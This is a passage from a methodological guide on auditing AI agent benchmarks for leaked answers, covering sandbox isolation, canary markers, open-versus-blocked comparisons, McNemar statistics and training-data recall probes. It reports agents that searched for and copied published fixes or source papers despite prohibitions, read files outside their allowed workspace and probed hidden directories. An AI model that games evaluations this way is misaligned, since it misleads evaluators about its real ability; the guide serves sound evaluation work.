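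The safest course is to keep the answer off the agent's machine. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev et al., 2026) does this for twelve research problems in physics, astronomy and neuroscience. Each problem has a manifest, a file that assigns every other file a role, such as training data, test input or ground truth. The harness copies only the files with a public role into the agent's sandbox, which is offline and has six tools. The correct answers and the expert's reference solution stay on the host computer, where the grader scores the agent's work after the run. Because the agent can't search the web, eight of the problems come with a selection of papers and notes.

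A manifest lists the files the agent may receive. If the person preparing the task forgets to label a file, the agent doesn't receive it, and the mistake wastes a trial run instead of revealing the answer. But the manifest covers only the files that the harness copies. It can't remove a fixed version of the billing package already installed in the sandbox, so the auditor still has to search the machine.

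### An empty context

Limits on tools and files do not remove text that the harness itself puts into the prompt. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets out detailed rules for removing that text. The benchmark will test whether skills, which are folders of written instructions that an agent can load when it needs them, improve the agent's work in four harnesses. It compares runs with memory on and off. The researchers have published the design but no results yet, so nobody has measured the effect of the rules.

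For a run with memory off, the rules are as follows:

1. Create a new temporary workspace. An old one might contain a half-finished fix or the output of earlier tests.
2. Start a new session, and never resume or continue another. A resumed session brings back the earlier conversation, including everything that the agent read in it.
3. Give the run its own directories for history, cached files and memory, and share none of them with other runs.
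4. Switch off the harness's general memory. If the harness doesn't allow this, give the run a fresh, empty memory store.
5. After the run, collect only the files it produced, the logs and the measurements. Write nothing from it into the context of a later run.

Runs may share the credentials that connect the harness to the model, but not any project memory that the harness loads automatically. Harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex read instruction files from both the project and the user's configuration at the start of every session. The user's file is normally outside the workspace, so creating a new workspace does not remove it. Claude Code also saves notes that the agent writes for itself and reloads them in later sessions. In the billing case, advice from last week's attempt could be in any of these places, even after the auditor has deleted the summary from the project folder.

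The rule against writing anything back keeps repeated runs independent. Dong and colleagues plan to run each combination of settings three times. If the agent could read in the second run what it had learned in the first, the average of the three results would partly measure learning from one run to the next.

The same design allows network connections only to the model, unless a task declares another service it needs, such as a database of crystal structures. The publication behind a task and the sites that hold its data are always blocked. The harness records every network request. If an agent tries to reach a blocked source, the researchers report the attempt and do not count the run's result.

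Leaving out such runs could make an agent look better than it is. In one baseline run by Kouremetis and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on a task for more than 200 messages before it searched for the solution. If agents often start searching when they are stuck, many of the excluded runs would have failed. Kouremetis and colleagues found no strong pattern in when cheating began, so the bias may be small. Still, if the block held, the agent gained nothing from the attempt, so the auditor can count the result and report the attempt next to it.

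### Summaries that cross the boundary

Isolation is harder when an experiment depends on passing notes from one run to the next. In *RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026), an agent adjusts a small neural network's training while it is under way. A second agent, the meta-agent, then studies the results and rewrites the prompt, playbook and code library that later agents will receive. An archive keeps each version with its scores and a change log. *RSI-Opt* reserved six tasks to test whether the material also helps on unfamiliar work, so the meta-agents were not supposed to learn anything about those tasks.

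The harness recorded every tool call, and the researchers scanned the records for paths outside each agent's own workspace. In 528 transcripts from the agents that adjusted the training, the scan flagged one of 18,895 calls, and a review found no direct reads of other runs, task scripts or data. In 20 transcripts from meta-agents, it flagged 12 of 949 calls. Two meta-agents had read example files outside their workspace before the researchers restricted access to the file system. The first meta-agent's file had nothing to do with the tests, but the second's described a reserved task. The researchers barred the second meta-agent's version, and one later version based on it, from further development and the final selection.

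In the final configuration, each agent's shell runs in separate namespaces, an operating-system feature that gives a process its own view of files, network and user accounts. The shell has no network access, graphics processors or credentials. The agent can write only to its own folder. It can read the rest of the project except for other runs, task scripts, data, logs and examples, which are hidden. Some later meta-agents listed the hidden directories and found them empty or containing only their own folder.

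Two gaps remained. Other parts of the cluster's shared file system were still visible, and the code that the agents wrote ran inside the training process, outside the shell's isolation. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that records of shell and file calls can't show everything that this code accessed. A clean scan is therefore good evidence about the agents' own tool calls but weaker evidence about the programs they wrote.

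Meta-agents could also read the archive's scores and change logs for versions they had not built on. Something about the reserved task may have passed from the exposed meta-agent into a summary, and from there into a version whose author never opened the file. Lu and colleagues say their audit can't settle whether this happened, and they present it as a limitation. But a successful proposal for training an image model did spread through the archive, appearing in unrelated versions after their meta-agents had read archive summaries. To rule out indirect exposure, the researchers would have needed a record of what the archive contained at each point and which agents read it.

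In the billing task, if last week's agent saw the maintainers' fix, deleting the fix is not enough, because the agent's summary and any later notes based on it may repeat the fix in other words. The auditor should trace each note back to its source or leave all of them out of the blocked run.

### A configuration for the billing task

For a blocked run of the billing task, the auditor could let the agent keep the shell, which a programmer would normally have, and use the operating system to limit what the shell can reach.

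| Part of the set-up | What the agent keeps | What it loses | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project files | The faulty program, the visible tests and the bug report | The maintainers' fix, the hidden tests and the version history | The agent needs the program to work out a fix; the grader can keep the rest on another machine |
| Shell | All installed programs, inside an operating-system boundary | Any view of files outside the project and the system's own programs | The boundary also covers programs that the agent writes |
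| Built-in file tools | Reading and editing within the project | All other paths | The boundary around the shell may not cover these tools |
| Packages | The required packages, installed in advance | The package registry | The registry offers a version of the program with the fix |
| Network | The connection to the model | Every other connection | The fix is on public sites |
| Documentation | Offline manuals for the language and the packages | The billing program's release notes | The release notes may describe the fix |
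| Instruction files | How to build the program and run its tests | The user's own file, and any advice from earlier attempts | The agent needs the build steps, but the advice may contain the answer |
| Notes and memory | An empty memory store | Last week's summary and all earlier conversations | The summary may contain the method or the answer |
| Results | A way to submit the finished fix | Any way to leave notes for the next run | Later runs have to start from the same point |

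The instruction files need editing by hand. If the auditor deletes them entirely, the agent may spend much of its time working out how to start the tests, which would make the run harder for a reason unrelated to the fix. The auditor also has to judge which documentation to remove. A manual page on how the language rounds numbers is ordinary help, even if it explains the bug.

The prompt should state which tools are available and that there is no network access, so that the agent doesn't use up its steps finding out. It should also prohibit looking for existing solutions. If an agent probes the boundary anyway, the auditor knows it did so despite an explicit rule.

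An auditor comparing several harnesses also has to give them equivalent tools. Otherwise a harness with a built-in code search, for example, could lead to more passes whether or not the agent had seen the answer. Dong and colleagues therefore attach the list of tools to the task, connect every harness to the same set, and disable any tool that only one harness offers.

### A check with a harmless marker

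Before the real runs, the auditor should test whether the configuration works. Gore's tests are a useful model because several come in pairs. One pair checks that the agent can use a permitted tool and that a prohibited tool fails. Other pairs do the same for approved and unapproved websites, and for permitted and prohibited folders. If the tests checked only that prohibited actions fail, a machine on which nothing worked would pass them all. Gore also planted canary tokens, distinctive pieces of text that, if they appear in the agent's output, show that it has taken in the content containing them.

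For the billing task, the auditor can plant a random string unrelated to the fix wherever the answer could be. One copy goes into a dummy file with the same name and location as the maintainers' fix. Others go into last week's summary, the user's instruction file and the harness's memory. The auditor puts a different string, the control, into a project file the agent is supposed to read.

A short script then searches for both strings, using each of the agent's tools with the agent's permissions. The auditor also starts a session and searches the full text that the harness sends to the model. The script should find only the control in the blocked configuration and both strings in the open one. If it doesn't find the marker in the open configuration, it is searching the wrong places, and its result for the blocked configuration is not evidence that the marker is out of the agent's reach.

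To check that nothing passes between runs, the auditor can start two trial sessions in a row. During the first, a script writes a new marker into the workspace, the scratch directory, the cache and the memory store. The marker should be gone when the second session begins.

A script is better for these checks than asking the agent to look for the marker, because an agent that could open the file may choose not to. In one of Gore's tests, an agent was supposed to read a document with a hidden instruction, and no control was in place to stop it. Before reaching the document, it found a security-scanning skill, identified the request as a likely attack and never opened the document. It didn't do this again in similar tests. An auditor who had seen only that run could have wrongly concluded that a control had blocked the agent.

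The auditor should repeat the check on every machine and after every update to the harness, since a sandbox that fails to start may leave only a warning in the log. The markers can also stay in place during the real runs if the real fix is stored elsewhere. If a marker appears in a transcript, the block failed in that run, and the auditor can exclude that run. The check can't reveal a route where nobody planted a marker, such as a forgotten copy of the fixed package in a cache, so the auditor still needs to search for leak routes.

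## Comparing runs with and without access

Once the markers show that the block works, the auditor runs every task in both configurations. In an open run, the agent can reach the reference solution or the notes. In a blocked run of the same task, it can't. The access gap is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{access gap} = S_{\text{open}} - S_{\text{blocked}}$$

An agent that passes 75% of the tasks in open runs and 45% in blocked runs has an access gap of 0.30. Shao and colleagues call the equivalent quantity the Mislead gap:

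$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

The first term is the score obtained through a shortcut, and the second is the score on the same task without it. The two gaps can differ because an agent with access to the answer doesn't always look at it. If it looks on only a few tasks, the access gap over the whole benchmark will be small, even if seeing the answer determines the result on those tasks.

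### What has to stay the same

The gap reflects access only if nothing else changes between the two runs. The auditor therefore uses the same tasks, model version, harness, step and time limits, and scorer in both. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), a study of coding agents, starts both sides of each comparison from separate copies of the same prepared project. On one of its benchmarks, a script also checks the starting commit and the network block, and stops the run if either is wrong.

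The prompts have to describe different tools, but a ban on looking for existing solutions should appear in both or in neither, since Kouremetis and colleagues found that such a ban changes agents' behaviour by itself. A ban in both prompts will probably make the gap smaller, because fewer agents will look up the answer in the open runs. Other wording matters too, as the coding-tool company Cursor found when its agents tried to retrieve fixes more often after being told to keep working without stopping.

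A scorer's results can vary even if nobody changes it. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one configuration 23 times on the same 95 tasks, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. Part of this variation came from the agent, and the rest came from the grader, a language model that wrote new criteria for each task in every run. If the runs are independent, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 7.6 points, so a gap of that size between one open run and one blocked run would be little evidence that access affected the score. The auditor can remove the grader's share of the variation by fixing the criteria in advance or by using tests that always give the same result for the same submission.

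Some runs will fail because a machine crashed. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), another comparison of coding harnesses, leaves such runs out of its paired analyses. An auditor can also drop each crashed run and its matching run, but should first check that blocking access didn't cause the crash.

### Agents that looked and agents that didn't

Evaluators could do fewer runs by skipping the blocked ones and comparing the open runs in which the agent retrieved the answer with those in which it didn't. *What Does a Harness Buy?* has figures of this kind from an early round in which agents had network access. DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 runs. Among the runs that counted towards the score, the pass rate was 96% when the model fetched the fix and 71% when it never used the network.

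The 25-point difference may not be the effect of the fix, because the agents chose when to look. Fixes for well-documented bugs may be easy to find, and those bugs may also be easy to repair, in which case the agents would have passed many of the tasks anyway. If the agents instead searched mainly when they were stuck, the comparison would understate how much the fix helped. The figures also combine two families of models, and the stronger one may have searched more. The study discarded all these results and blocked the network for its later runs.

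Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, went further and reran the affected questions with the source blocked. They tested three web-searching agents from Perplexity, which lets users exclude individual sites. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a hard test across many subjects; SimpleQA, which has short factual questions; and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. Copies of all three were on Hugging Face, a dataset-hosting site, and third parties had uploaded some of them without the originals' access controls. A run counted as contaminated if the agent retrieved a Hugging Face page whose address contained the benchmark's name.

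| Benchmark | Share of runs that retrieved a copy, across the three agents |
|---|---|
| HLE | 3.4% |
| SimpleQA | 1.0–1.2% |
| GPQA | 1.9–4.2% |

When the researchers blocked Hugging Face and reran the contaminated questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15%. The similar figure that NIST cites therefore applies to a small part of each benchmark. Even if this means 15 percentage points, the fall would lower the overall HLE score by only about half a point, because it affects just 3.4% of the questions. Han and colleagues point out that differences of about one point can change the ranking on a benchmark like HLE. Their count of contaminated questions is probably too low, because it missed copies on other sites or under other names.

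When the site was blocked, one of the agents, Sonar Deep Research, scored lower on the GPQA questions for which it had previously retrieved a copy, which suggests that the copies had helped it. In the open runs, agents had done no better on questions where they retrieved a copy than on the others, and sometimes slightly worse. The questions on which Sonar Deep Research found a copy were probably harder for it, which hid the benefit in that comparison.

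On the full benchmarks, switching off web search cut scores on HLE and SimpleQA far more than blocking Hugging Face did. Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on HLE with search as without it. Search also finds legitimate evidence, so attributing the whole drop to leaked answers would greatly overstate how much the agents depended on them. Limiting search to pages from before a benchmark's release also lowered scores on HLE and SimpleQA. Some of the later pages may have contained the questions and answers, although the date filter was imperfect.

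The rerun has its own weakness because it covered only questions on which the open run had found a copy. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers measure the effect of tools and skills on agents, gives an example that applies here. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, with or without a certain website, and happens to visit the site only in runs that succeed. Its accuracy on the questions where it visited the site is 100%, but an independent rerun of those questions without the site gives about 50%, even though the site made no difference. Real agents are unlikely to fit this pattern exactly, and the bias can go in either direction. The auditor can avoid it by using one set of open runs to choose the tasks, then measuring the gap with new open and blocked runs of those tasks.

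### Answers that agents copied but didn't need

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark of longer programming tasks. A language model read the transcripts of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 without knowing which had passed. It judged that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the passing runs. When Cursor removed the version history and restricted internet access to package registries, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

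Passes that used a retrieved fix made up about 55 points of the original score, but the block lowered the score by only 14. If all of that loss came from those tasks, the model still passed about three quarters of them without the fix. This is close to the two thirds that Dan and colleagues found when they blocked GitHub. The models may have recalled some of the fixes, but both results show that counting copied solutions overstates how much a score depends on copying.

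The block also changed the rankings. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in several programming languages, Cursor lists 18 combinations of model and effort setting. Its own model, Composer 2.5, fell from ninth in the open runs to last in the blocked ones. Opus 4.6 at its highest setting lost only 0.3 points and rose from fifteenth to eighth. Cursor blocked access to the history and the web together, so we can't tell from its results which mattered more.

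The gap can also be small because the tasks are too easy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined the web pages that Gemini Deep Research visited for 100 medical exam questions. For 60 of the questions, it visited a page with both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without. The model may not have needed the pages, but a score of 97% without search leaves little room for a gap to appear. The study also found that reaching a dataset or exam site often doesn't help. When another agent's searches returned such sites, its accuracy was higher on four of the six benchmarks and lower on the other two. It gained more clearly from pages that contained the answer. A detector that checks only web addresses, like the one Han and colleagues used, can't detect whether a page contains the answer.

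### From an exposed answer to a misleading score

An auditor has to read the transcripts to tell whether an agent used the answer. Shao and colleagues divide the problem into three steps. First, the set-up has to expose a shortcut, such as a readable solution. Then the agent has to exploit it. Finally, the score has to be misleading, which happens if the grader credits the shortcut as though it were the ability under test.

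One step does not guarantee the next. An agent may open a hidden file without it influencing the submission, or copy hidden labels into its answer and still score zero. The third step can also occur without the second. In a task from the benchmark WildClawBench, the agent read a book chapter and stopped without writing the required summary, and the grader gave the empty submission full marks. A search for suspicious commands would flag the first two cases, where the score is not misleading, and miss the WildClawBench case.

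Their method, HackDetect, follows the same steps. It first establishes what the task was meant to test, what the agent was allowed to use and what should have stayed hidden. A broad filter then picks out events that might matter, such as reading a private file. A language model, GPT-5.5, examines these events one at a time. It can read the saved files but can't run anything, and it decides whether there was a shortcut, whether the agent used it and whether the grader rewarded the result. For each decision, it must cite the exact event, lines of the submission and grading record, and a further check rejects citations to records that don't exist.

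Shao and colleagues tested the judge on 53 hand-labelled transcripts from Frontier Science, a set of scientific research tasks from OpenAI. The judge flagged 29 of the 38 cases in which the agent had transcribed the source paper, a recall of 0.76. It also wrongly flagged two of the 12 cases in which the agent had derived the answer itself, so 29 of its 31 flags were correct, a precision of 0.94. The remaining three cases involved memorisation, and the judge correctly did not flag them. With so few examples, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.61 to 0.87. Almost three quarters of these transcripts involved copying, and precision would be lower in a set with much less of it, because false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags.

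The researchers then applied the method to 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. The highest rate was on Frontier Science, where 331 of 494 transcripts (67.0%) were positive. Agents had mostly found the source paper and copied its solution. The 494 transcripts were the passes from 960 runs, so about two thirds of the passes were misleading, not two thirds of all runs. The two models, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, had similar rates.

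The other rates need more caution. For SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual, Terminal-Bench and WildClawBench, the researchers audited only transcripts that already looked suspicious, so the 21.7% positive rate for SWE-bench Verified, for example, is weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole. AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks, had 24 positives out of 36, but a task counted as positive if a shortcut was available, whether or not the agent took it. In one of the 24, the expected results of a database operation were stored where the agent could have read them, but it never opened them and wrote a genuine program.

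Five cases had a comparison score from which Shao and colleagues could calculate G:

| Case | What produced the inflated score | G |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | The grader gave full marks to an empty submission | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench, first case | A loophole in the grading process | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench, second case | The agent reconstructed hidden targets from the grader's feedback | 0.835 |
| Causal discovery | The order of the variables revealed the direction of cause and effect | 0.621 |
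| Frontier Science | The agent could find the source paper | 0.447 |

These gaps show how large the distortion can be in a bad case, not its average across benchmarks. The researchers built the causal discovery case themselves to test the method. Only the Frontier Science gap concerns access to a worked answer.

Even that gap of 0.447 may not come from rerunning the tasks with the source paper blocked. Shao and colleagues describe it as the drop in score without the paper, based on source-free runs of the same tasks. But they also report that transcripts closely matching the source averaged 0.850 and the rest averaged 0.403, a difference of exactly 0.447. If the rest are the source-free runs, the agents' own behavior determined which group each run fell into, as in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. Blocking the paper and rerunning every task could then give a noticeably different gap.

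### A worked example

Suppose the auditor has 40 bug-fixing tasks like the billing task and runs each once open and once blocked. The agent passes 30 tasks in the open runs and 18 in the blocked runs.

| | Passed blocked | Failed blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed open | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Failed open | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 22 | 40 |

The access gap is (30 − 18) / 40 = 0.30. It comes entirely from the 14 tasks that the agent passed only with access and the two that it passed only without. The other 24 tasks had the same result in both runs.

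McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 if access made no difference. In that case, each of the 16 changed results would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of two or fewer heads in 16 tosses is 137 in 65,536. Doubling it to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.004, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

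The exact version of the test is conservative, so it can miss real differences when there are few tasks. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Here it gives a p-value of about 0.002, which leads to the same conclusion.

The auditor also needs a range for the size of the gap. If *b* is the number of tasks passed only open, *c* the number passed only blocked and *n* the number of tasks, the approximate standard error is

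$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{40}\sqrt{16 - \frac{144}{40}} \approx 0.088$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about 0.13 to 0.47. Access clearly helped, but 40 tasks are too few to tell whether it raised the score by 15 points or 45. Pairing the runs by task narrows the interval because a hard task is hard in both runs. The same scores on two different sets of 40 tasks would have given a wider interval, from about 0.10 to 0.50.

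### Chance, repeated runs and other tasks

The agent may not have needed the answer on every one of the 14 tasks it passed only with access, since chance can turn a pass into a failure. Zhang points out that, for the same reason, the two tasks passed only in the blocked run don't show that access did any harm. If results changed by chance as often as in the 22-model study of Cybench, about eight of the 40 would change even if access stayed the same.

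A few repetitions don't solve the problem for individual tasks. In another of Zhang's examples, an agent has an even chance of passing every task in both conditions, and the evaluator runs each task three times per condition. About 34% of the tasks will still have fewer passes without access than with it, although access affects none of them. Adding more tasks doesn't reduce this percentage. An auditor who wants to identify the tasks on which the agent needed the answer needs many runs of each task.

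Running each task five times in each condition makes the estimate of the overall gap more precise, but the 200 pairs still cover only 40 tasks, so the auditor shouldn't analyse them as if they came from 200 tasks. A simple method is to calculate each task's pass rate in both conditions, take the difference, and average these differences over the tasks. The standard error is the standard deviation of the 40 differences divided by the square root of 40.

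Tasks from the same project may also resemble each other. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a test of changes to a small coding agent, one change gained 4.1 percentage points on 128 tasks from 19 code repositories. The gain was 2.9 standard deviations of the noise between runs, so the change very probably helped on those tasks. But when the analysis treated each repository as a unit, the p-value was 0.0405, above the study's threshold of 0.025, so the gain might not have carried over to other repositories. An access gap needs the same check if the auditor wants to generalize it to projects outside the sample.

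An auditor who compares many models will also find some large gaps by chance. With 12 independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 46% chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of command-line agents, corrected for this in its 12 comparisons between pairs of systems by using the Holm method, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 / 12, or about 0.00417. If the p-value in the worked example were the smallest of 12, the exact value of 0.00418 would just miss this limit and the mid-p value would pass, so the auditor should choose the test before seeing the results.

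### Which question each comparison answers

Zhang argues that studies of tools and skills often seem to disagree because they answer different causal questions. One study cited in the review found that agents succeeded more often in runs where they retrieved a skill than in runs where they didn't. But on the tasks where they retrieved one, they did worse than in paired runs with skills switched off. Both results can be correct, because the first mostly reflects which tasks the agents chose to retrieve skills for.

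The same distinctions apply to reference answers:

| Comparison | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, open against blocked | How much the score depends on access in this set-up | How access helped, or on which tasks |
| Open runs that used the answer against open runs that didn't | When agents look for the answer | Whether looking raised the score |
| Open against blocked, only on tasks where the agent looked in the open run | How results changed on those tasks under this procedure | The effect of looking, unless the auditor can rule out selection |
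| Two continuations from the moment the agent looked, with and without the answer | What reading the answer changed at that point | The effect of access over the whole run |
| Open against blocked under a common limit on cost | Which configuration does better for the same money | The full effect of access when cost doesn't matter |

Restarting an agent from a saved point isolates the effect of reading the answer. For the billing agent, the auditor would save the state of the machine and the conversation just before the agent opened the maintainers' fix. One copy of the agent would then receive the file and the other an error message. This works only if the auditor can restore the full state and give both copies the same remaining budget. The comparison also leaves out earlier effects, such as the time the agent spent searching for the file.

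The number of steps needs its own comparison because an agent that copies a fix usually finishes sooner. In one study in Zhang's review, web agents did better with extra learned material, but the advantage often disappeared when the plain agent could take 15 steps instead of 10. The extra material may mainly have made up for a shortage of steps. Likewise, a blocked agent that runs out of steps in an access audit might have solved the task if it had been allowed more. The auditor should set the same generous limit for both conditions in advance and report how many steps each run used. The auditor should not try to equalise the number actually used, since saving steps is part of the effect of access.

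### Separating solution files from notes

A simple open run gives the agent both the solution files and its earlier notes, so the access gap combines their effects. To separate them, the auditor can use a two-by-two design, in which each task runs in all four combinations. Suppose the 40 tasks give these numbers of passes:

| | Solution files available | Solution files blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Notes available | 30 | 26 |
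| Notes stripped | 29 | 18 |

The original comparison is between 30 passes with both the notes and the solution files available and 18 with neither. The agent gets 26 passes with only the notes and 29 with only the solution files, so adding the notes to the solution files gains just one more pass.

Removing both the notes and the solution files from the fully open configuration reduces passes by 12, but removing only the notes reduces them by one, and removing only the solution files reduces them by four. An auditor who removed one source at a time would have seen only the two smaller drops, which misleadingly suggest that neither source matters much. The two sources can replace each other, so the agent loses few passes unless both are removed. Statisticians call this an interaction and calculate it as the effect of removing the notes when the solution files are available, minus the effect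 when they are not: (30 − 29) − (26 − 18) = −7 passes, or −0.175 as a share of the tasks.

The interaction is harder to measure than either effect because it combines the noise of four sets of runs. Estimating it as precisely as a single gap takes roughly twice as many tasks. With only 40 tasks, the auditor may be able to show that notes helped when the solution files were blocked, but not how much the two sources overlap.

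The notes have to be identical in both cells of the top row, so the auditor should save them before the experiment and give every run a fresh copy. The auditor should also check the saved notes against the reference solution. If last week's summary includes the maintainers' fix, the runs with notes and no solution files still have access to the answer, and their 26 passes aren't evidence that the agent learned a method.

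## Checking for answers recalled from training

In the worked example, the agent passed 18 of the 40 tasks with both the solution files and the notes blocked. It may have worked out all 18 fixes, or the model may have seen some of them in training. Even a perfect block can't rule out recall, because a memorised fix is already in the model's weights. Recall also shrinks the access gap, since an agent that remembers a fix can pass the task even when the answer is blocked.

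Auditors can test for recall by taking away what the model needs to work out the answer, by using tasks newer than its training data, by altering known tasks, or by comparing the agent's work with the reference text.

### Closed-book runs

In a closed-book run of the billing task, the model would get the bug report but no program and no shell. If it names a helper function that the maintainers added in their fix, it has almost certainly seen the fix before. If it only suggests rounding after the tax, that is much weaker evidence, since a good programmer might suggest the same after reading the report. The auditor should therefore look for details that nobody could deduce from the report.

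*MemDev-Bench* uses "closed-book" differently, for a protocol closer to a blocked run. The agent can't reach solutions or the version history, but it keeps its local tools and can install packages.

The result also depends on whether the model has to answer. *RECON* (2026), a test of agents' memory over long case files, gave three models all 1,604 of its questions without the files and told them to abstain if they weren't confident. It flagged questions that at least two of the models answered correctly, so a question that only one model had memorised stayed in. The three models later scored poorly without the files on the final set of 1,414 questions, but *RECON* points out that this was bound to happen, because the set consists of questions they had mostly failed. An auditor should test the model under audit, on tasks that weren't selected because that model had failed them.

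### Guesses without computation

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) required an answer to every question. It divides 20 published astrophysics papers into 111 tasks, each with a numerical result, such as the number of stars in a catalogue that meet four criteria. The agent gets the data, tools for running code and the text of the paper, in which a language model has masked the numbers that would reveal the answers. An answer is correct if it falls within a tolerance that the paper's authors set.

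The researchers call the closed-book run a "no-computation" baseline. They removed the tools for running code and made the models submit their best guess for every task. They did this ten times per paper, with the models' extended reasoning both on and off. In a separate run, they gave the agents their tools back and left the numbers in the papers unmasked.

| Model | Normal score | Without computation | Numbers unmasked |
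|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 22% | 5.0–5.1% | 19% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 19% | 4.1–5.4% | 16% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 7.6–8.1% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 1.8–2.5% | 16% |
| o3 | 16% | 8.0–8.3% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 5.9–6.0% | 22% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 7.1–8.0% | 23% |

All the rates without computation were below 9%. Ye and colleagues conclude that leakage is not a concern in their set-up, but warn that the rate is not a strict upper bound on contamination. For example, a model might remember a paper's criteria for selecting stars but not how many stars met them, and that memory would help only once the model could run code. The rate can also overstate recall, because an informed guess may fall within the tolerance.

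The rates are small in absolute terms but large relative to the normal scores. o3 guessed about 8% of the answers and scored only 16% with its tools. Recall and guesswork could therefore account for up to half of its score, and possibly more if the tools helped it use what it remembered. The share could also be smaller, since o3 might have computed some of the answers it was able to guess.

Ye and colleagues report that when the paper's values were left unmasked, certain agents scored 15–20% or more above their baseline by copying them, often after several failed attempts at the calculation, although the prompt prohibited this. In percentage points, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained that much, rising by 27 points. Three other models gained seven to nine points, and the remaining three lost two or three. The unmasked scores come from a single run, so the smaller changes may be noise. Seeing the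 paper's values helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet far more than anything it could produce without computation. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may remember more.

### Retrieval and recall in the same benchmark

Later work has done more to separate answers the agent finds from answers the model remembers. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 historical bugs from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. The agent gets an incident report and the code from before the fix, and has to identify the faulty blocks.

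In early runs, agents searched for and retrieved the commits with the historical fixes. The folder names also contained each bug's public issue number, which made the fix easy to look up. The researchers deleted the later commits, renamed the folders and added a guard, a program that searches the agent's visible reasoning, commands and tool results for the issue number. They discarded and reran every flagged attempt until each bug had three clean ones. For GPT-5.4, the guard flagged 102 of 360 attempts (28.3%) before the researchers deleted the later commits and 4 of 360 (1.1%) afterwards. In the cleaned folders, it also flagged four attempts by GPT-5.5, three by GPT-6 Astra and none by Claude Opus 5.5.

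The 28.3% doesn't measure deliberate cheating. Of the matches in GPT-5.4's early attempts, 1,007 were in tool results and only 16 in its own commands, so an agent could trigger the guard just by listing the project's history. The guard also can't detect when a model recalls a bug without mentioning the bug's number.

To test for recall from training, Jiang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 without the code, tools or internet access. They left out 54 bugs whose reports named the exact file or function at fault, and gave the model three attempts at each of the other 66. The table shows what share of the faulty files and functions the model named.

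| What GPT-5.4 received | Files | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| Report, code and tools | 76.0% | 46.7% |
| Report with its issue number | 43.9% | 17.1% |
| Report without its issue number | 42.7% | 21.1% |
| Project name and issue number only | 0% | 0% |

Giving the model the issue number made no clear difference, although it should have helped if the model had memorized the fixes by issue number. The model also failed to identify the issue number from the report in all 360 attempts. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce parts of the fix for a SWE-bench Verified task from the task's identifier alone.

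Still, GPT-5.4 named more than 40% of the faulty files without seeing any code. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it knew how the projects were organised or used clues in the reports, such as the names of related classes. Access to the code more than doubled the share of functions it found, which suggests that it found many of them by exploring the code. But the same increase would appear if seeing the code reminded the model of the fix, and the researchers say they can't rule out memorisation. They ran these probes only on GPT-5.4, so the results don't show whether GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest score on the benchmark, relied on memorisation.

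### Newer tasks and newer code

An auditor can compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff. Higher scores on the older tasks may mean that the model recalled the answers, but those tasks may also be easier. The model may also have seen answers to the newer tasks, either because the developer continued training it on later text or because a project's maintainers copied a fix from an older project.

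In a related test, Jiang and colleagues found almost no correlation between a bug's age and how well a model diagnosed it. The correlation was −0.027 for GPT-5.4 and ranged from −0.112 to 0.062 across the 13 models they compared. This is weaker evidence than a comparison across the training cutoff, because age might make no difference if a model had seen all the fixes in training.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, gave models the first 40% of a hunk, a block of changed lines in a reference fix, and asked them to write the rest. It repeated the test with other code from the same repositories, written before or after each model's training cutoff. The code from after the cutoff served as a control, showing how often a model can complete a hunk by prediction alone. Three Claude models had memorised parts of the repositories, but none reproduced the benchmark's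 hunks more often than other code from before the cutoff. This doesn't rule out that the models had seen the fixes in training, because they might have seen the other older code too.

The study also checked whether models passed more tasks in repositories they could reproduce almost word for word. Claude Opus 5's pass rate was 8.9 percentage points higher on its 33 such repositories (interval −4.6 to 21.9), while Claude Opus 5.5's was 4.6 points lower on its 56 (interval −17.6 to 7.9). Neither result shows that memorisation helped. But as *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* notes, failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, and the interval for Opus 5 includes a large benefit.

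### Altered versions of known tasks

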